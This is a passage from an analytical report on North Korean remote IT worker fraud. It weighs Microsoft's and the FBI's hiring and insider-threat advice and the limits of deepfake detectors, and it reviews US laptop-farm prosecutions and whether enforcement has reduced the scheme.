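A hired worker has legitimate access to the company's systems, so Microsoft recommends handling the case as an insider threat. A small, trusted group should investigate, because the worker may have accomplices or other personas among his colleagues. If he learns of the investigation, he could copy data or destroy evidence before the company cuts off his access. The group should first work out which systems, people and suppliers he can reach, then look for other accounts that share his addresses or habits. It should also find out whether the name he uses belongs to a real person, who may be a victim of identity theft.

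Microsoft leaves the timing of the dismissal to the company. Waiting may expose more of the network, but it also gives the worker longer to take data. Agarwal and Jamodkar warn that the worker's open sessions can outlast a password reset, so the company has to end those too. Microsoft adds that a full forensic check may be necessary afterwards, in case he has left remote management software behind.

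Microsoft also suggests analysing the persona's pictures with "open-source tools such as FaceForensics++", which is misleading. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) presents a database of about 1.5 million manipulated images and a benchmark for comparing detectors. Researchers use it to train and test detection software, so an employer who downloaded it would still need a detector to check Ellison's photograph.

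Detectors with similar names exist, but they are not necessarily reliable. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested one they call FaceForensics on videos. It caught 83% of the deepfakes but also labelled 86% of the genuine videos as fake. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) found that every leading detector it tested had significant limitations in more varied, realistic conditions, despite near-perfect results on existing datasets.

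### The cost to honest applicants

Microsoft warns that a worker need not show every sign on its list, and that matching the signs doesn't prove someone is North Korean. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* explains that people who secretly hold several remote jobs can look much the same, because they too work remotely for money and deceive their employers. Okta, which sells login software, therefore also uses reports from employers before it links an identity to North Korea. Reporting someone with two jobs as a North Korean agent is a serious mistake, even though he may be breaking a contract.

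Many of the signs also fit honest people. A recent immigrant may have few local references and little online history, and a parent may work late at night. The eleven-country alert that the FBI helped prepare lists unnatural phrasing as a sign, which could count against anyone writing in a second language. According to the alert, North Koreans can use language models to avoid such phrasing. Employers can limit the harm by giving every applicant the same checks and by checking flagged applicants again instead of rejecting them outright.

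Microsoft has a commercial interest in its advice, since it sells most of the monitoring products it recommends. Agarwal and Jamodkar quote a grateful customer as saying, "You guys just signed next year's renewal with this". That doesn't make the advice wrong, and employers can follow most of the hiring advice without buying anything. But Microsoft's interest makes the FBI's guidance of 13 October 2026 a useful comparison.

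Microsoft and the FBI agree on the main point, that no single sign is enough to identify these workers. The FBI calls its approach "identity in depth", meaning that an employer keeps verifying identity throughout the job and combines signals that would mean little separately. It warns more forcefully than Microsoft about wrongly flagging honest people, writing that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false positives. It also advises against relying on lists of names used in past frauds, because they can shut out people whose identities were stolen.

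The FBI's advice is more specific about documents. It recommends E-Verify, the US government's online check of whether a new employee may work in the country, along with a US passport, several forms of identification or live verification. It says only that these make things harder for the worker, which seems right, since a stolen identity may match genuine government records. The FBI also has more recent evidence that workers now pay American facilitators to appear on camera, give fingerprints and take drug tests for them, so a North Korean can end up doing the job even after a real American has passed every check.

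## What the US prosecutions show

Facilitators who live in the United States can go to prison, and the cases against them supply names, dates and payments that Microsoft's report lacks. The report cites one such case, an indictment of two North Koreans and three facilitators, to show what the workers earn. Microsoft wrote that the Justice Department released the indictment on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted* is dated 23 January, and Computer Weekly's *US indicts five in fake North Korean IT contractor scandal* gives the same date, so Microsoft probably dropped a digit. Microsoft correctly copied the other figures, which are prosecutors' allegations that the group obtained work from at least 64 US companies between April 2018 and August 2024, and that ten of those companies paid a total of at least $866,255.

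On 30 June 2025, the day Microsoft's report appeared, the Justice Department announced actions against the scheme in 16 states. The report's text does not mention these actions, and the department's announcement does not mention Microsoft. Microsoft and the department may have coordinated the timing, but neither document gives evidence of this.

### How the June 2025 totals add up

The Justice Department counted 29 "known or suspected" laptop farms searched and about 200 computers seized. Each total combines two rounds of searches, eight months apart. In October 2024 agents searched eight places for a case in Massachusetts and took more than 70 laptops and remote access (KVM) devices. Between 10 and 17 June 2025 the FBI searched 21 more places for investigations based in Colorado, Missouri and Texas, and took about 137 laptops. Some of the 200 "computers" are therefore KVM devices, and the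 29 places did not all belong to one network.

The department also seized 29 financial accounts, which held only tens of thousands of dollars. Most of the money had presumably left the country by then. Alongside the searches, the department announced one new arrest and one plea agreement, both in the Massachusetts case.

### The Massachusetts case

Kejia Wang, of Edison, New Jersey, managed the American side of the operation. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, he travelled to Shenyang and Dandong twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme with people there, including a former classmate he knew was North Korean. He supervised at least five facilitators, who together kept hundreds of employers' computers in their homes. One of them was Zhenxing Wang, of New Brunswick.

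The two men also set up shell companies, including Hopana Tech and Independent Lab, that had websites and bank accounts but no employees or business. The websites made the workers look like staff of real American firms. The accounts took in millions of dollars from employers, much of which went to people overseas.

Between about 2021 and October 2024, the group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, and brought in more than $5 million. The six facilitators received at least $696,000, or roughly 14% of that. The companies lost at least another $3 million to legal fees, network repairs and other damage.

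Between 19 January and 2 April 2024, someone overseas also accessed the files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen files included some marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict exports of US military technology. The department has not said publicly what the files described or who ended up with them.

Kejia Wang pleaded guilty in September 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. Zhenxing Wang pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. In April 2026 Judge Nathaniel Gorton sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92. He also ordered them to forfeit a total of $600,000 and ordered Kejia Wang to pay $29,236 in restitution, about 1% of the companies' losses.

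The indictment also named six Chinese and two Taiwanese defendants. All eight were still at large in April 2026, when the State Department offered up to $5 million for information. The charges against them remain allegations.

### The Georgia case

The other indictment announced on 30 June accuses four North Koreans of stealing cryptocurrency from their employers. Prosecutors allege the four worked as a team in the United Arab Emirates. One of them, Kim Kwang Jin, used a stolen identity to get a job at a blockchain company in Atlanta in about December 2020. Another, Jong Pong Ju, joined a Serbian company as "Bryan Cho" in May 2021 and later recommended "Peter Xiao", an alias of a third member of the team.

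Both men eventually worked on projects that gave them access to their employers' cryptocurrency. In February 2022 Jong allegedly took about $175,000. The next month Kim allegedly took about $740,000 by altering two smart contracts, programs that move cryptocurrency when certain conditions are met. Kim had worked there for about 15 months by then, so a probation period of a few months would not have exposed him.

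All four were at large when the department announced the charges. The department reported no arrest in the case in its later announcements of November 2025 and April 2026, and no court has tested the allegations.

### Guilty pleas and new raids

On 14 November 2025 the Justice Department announced five more guilty pleas. Three were from a separate case in southern Georgia, where Americans had lent workers their names and hosted laptops for them between 2019 and 2022. The workers earned about $1.28 million. One of the three Americans, a soldier on active duty at the time, received at least $51,397, and the other two received $3,450 and $4,500. The three admitted knowing that the workers were outside the United States, but the department did not say they knew the workers were North Korean.

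The fourth plea came from Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 companies. A judge later sentenced him to 60 months, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

The fifth was Erick Prince, one of the facilitators in the January 2025 indictment that Microsoft cites. He had supplied companies with supposedly certified IT workers and earned more than $89,000. By November the department had raised its figure for pay from that scheme from $866,255 to $943,069. Another American in the case was awaiting trial, and a Mexican defendant was awaiting extradition from the Netherlands.

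The department said these schemes generated more than $2.2 million in revenue. The southern Georgia case and Prince's case alone account for that much, so the total seems to leave out what Didenko's customers earned. The same announcement covers more than $15 million in cryptocurrency that the government wanted to confiscate, but that money came from thefts by North Korean hackers, not IT workers' wages.

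Prince and Matthew Knoot, who ran another laptop farm, each received 18 months in prison. Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms* reports that the Justice Department counted them as the seventh and eighth laptop farm operators imprisoned in 2026. In Knoot's case, according to the department, companies paid the workers more than $250,000 and then spent over $500,000 checking and repairing their systems. Most or all of the pay was reported to the tax authorities as the income of the man whose identity the group had stolen.

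The Justice Department announced its next large operation on 13 October 2026. An indictment in Ohio charges 14 people: two Americans, ten people based in China and two whose names remain under seal. Prosecutors say the scheme brought in about $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and July 2025. The FBI arrested both Americans. One allegedly provided his name and a fraudulent driving licence, and the other allegedly hosted laptops at his home in Texas.

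The same announcement covered searches and other action at more than 40 homes in Texas in late September, where the FBI took about 187 laptops and KVM devices. News reports tended to merge the Texas raids with the Ohio indictment, as Woollacott (2026) did in *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea*. The $3 million comes from the indictment, though, and the department did not answer when Greig (2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*) asked whether the raids and the indictment were linked. Woollacott also quotes an FBI official as saying that each seized laptop "potentially represents one company", but 187 is too high as a count of companies because it includes KVM devices.

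In a newer case, John Kurrle, a 62-year-old from Virginia with a top secret security clearance, pleaded guilty on 28 October 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, reports that his co-conspirators used his identity and clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs, with limited success. According to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026), the applications led to nine job offers, some of which may have been made under a second person's name that the group also used. Kurrle is due to be sentenced in January 2027.

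### AI in the prosecutions

The department's announcements offer almost no support for Microsoft's account of how the workers use AI. Its releases on the January 2025 indictment, the June and November 2025 actions and the Wang sentences mention AI only when describing the California defence contractor's business. The methods they describe are forged documents, borrowed names, shell companies and remote access software.

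This is weak evidence that the defendants did not use AI. The releases only summarise the court documents, and to prove fraud a prosecutor has to show that a licence was false but need not identify the program that produced it. The thefts in the Georgia case and all of the southern Georgia scheme also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Massachusetts scheme ran until October 2024, the month Microsoft found a repository of altered photographs, so those workers could well have used similar tools.

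The US Treasury has mentioned AI only briefly. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT* (2026) reports that the Treasury said the networks it sanctioned on 28 October had used "artificial intelligence tools" among other technologies. The Treasury made this claim when announcing the sanctions, which it can impose without proving its case at trial.

### Who gets caught

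The January 2025 case and the Massachusetts, Georgia and Ohio cases together involve 33 defendants. The Justice Department has announced arrests or convictions for seven of them, six Americans and the Mexican held in the Netherlands. All seven are accused or convicted of acting as facilitators. Polish police arrested another facilitator, Didenko, in 2024. Like the Netherlands, Poland cooperates with the United States. Most of the workers live in China, Russia and North Korea, where US agents can't arrest them.

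On paper, sanctions reach further than arrests. The sanctions of 28 October 2026 cover Kim Ki Hyok, who leads a group of IT workers in Russia and makes sure they meet their earnings targets, according to Greig. Sanctions can make it harder for him to move money, but they won't put him in prison.

Facilitators are still worth catching because the scheme depends on them. Arresting one can cut off every worker whose laptop is in that facilitator's house, and the Wangs' network held hundreds of machines. But the workers can recruit a replacement, and some facilitators were paid only a few thousand dollars.

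### Whether enforcement has reduced the scheme

*DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that the scheme has persisted through several rounds of indictments since 2024. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the disruption from the Texas raids to be short-lived. CrowdStrike, which helped the FBI in that operation, wrote that disrupting a laptop farm would probably have only "a limited impact", mostly in the area of the raid. This assessment is more credible because CrowdStrike has little reason to play down an operation it took part in. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, told Otto that the raids are still worthwhile because they raise the North Koreans' costs by forcing them to rebuild.

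The sums in court are also small compared with the whole scheme. The Massachusetts, November 2025 and Ohio cases add up to about $10 million over more than seven years, though the defendants probably earned more, because prosecutors can only count the payments they trace. The lowest estimate of the scheme's revenue for 2024 alone is $350 million.

The seizures suggest that the workers may have adapted to the raids.

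| Searches | Places | Devices seized | Average per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, three states | 8 | Over 70 laptops and remote access devices | About 9 |
| June 2025, 14 states | 21 | About 137 laptops | 6.5 |
| September 2026, Texas | Over 40 | About 187 laptops and KVM devices | Under 5 |

The falling average could mean that facilitators now keep fewer laptops in each home. But there are only three data points, and the FBI may have moved on from large farms to smaller ones.

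Other changes are easier to connect with pressure from employers and police. Otto reports that CrowdStrike found workers disguising video capture cards, which can copy a laptop's screen, as webcams since May 2026. The FBI has also seen workers who lost their jobs threaten violence to demand payment, and pay Americans to intimidate companies in person. Some tactics in the FBI's October 2026 advisory, though, are years old. The advisory lists taking drug tests as a service workers now pay Americans for, but two of the men in the southern Georgia case took such tests for workers between 2019 and 2022.

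Long prison sentences may deter some potential facilitators, but they will be less effective with people who don't know they are helping North Koreans. According to Greig's account of the advisory, the workers look for Americans short of money and pose as East Asians who need a temporary US presence, or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. Someone who believes such a story has no reason to think warnings about North Korea apply to them.

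The revenue estimates can't show whether enforcement is working, because the latest ones specific to IT workers are for 2024, before most of these raids and convictions. An estimate for 2026 using the same method would be more useful, though better vetting by employers could also explain a drop in revenue.
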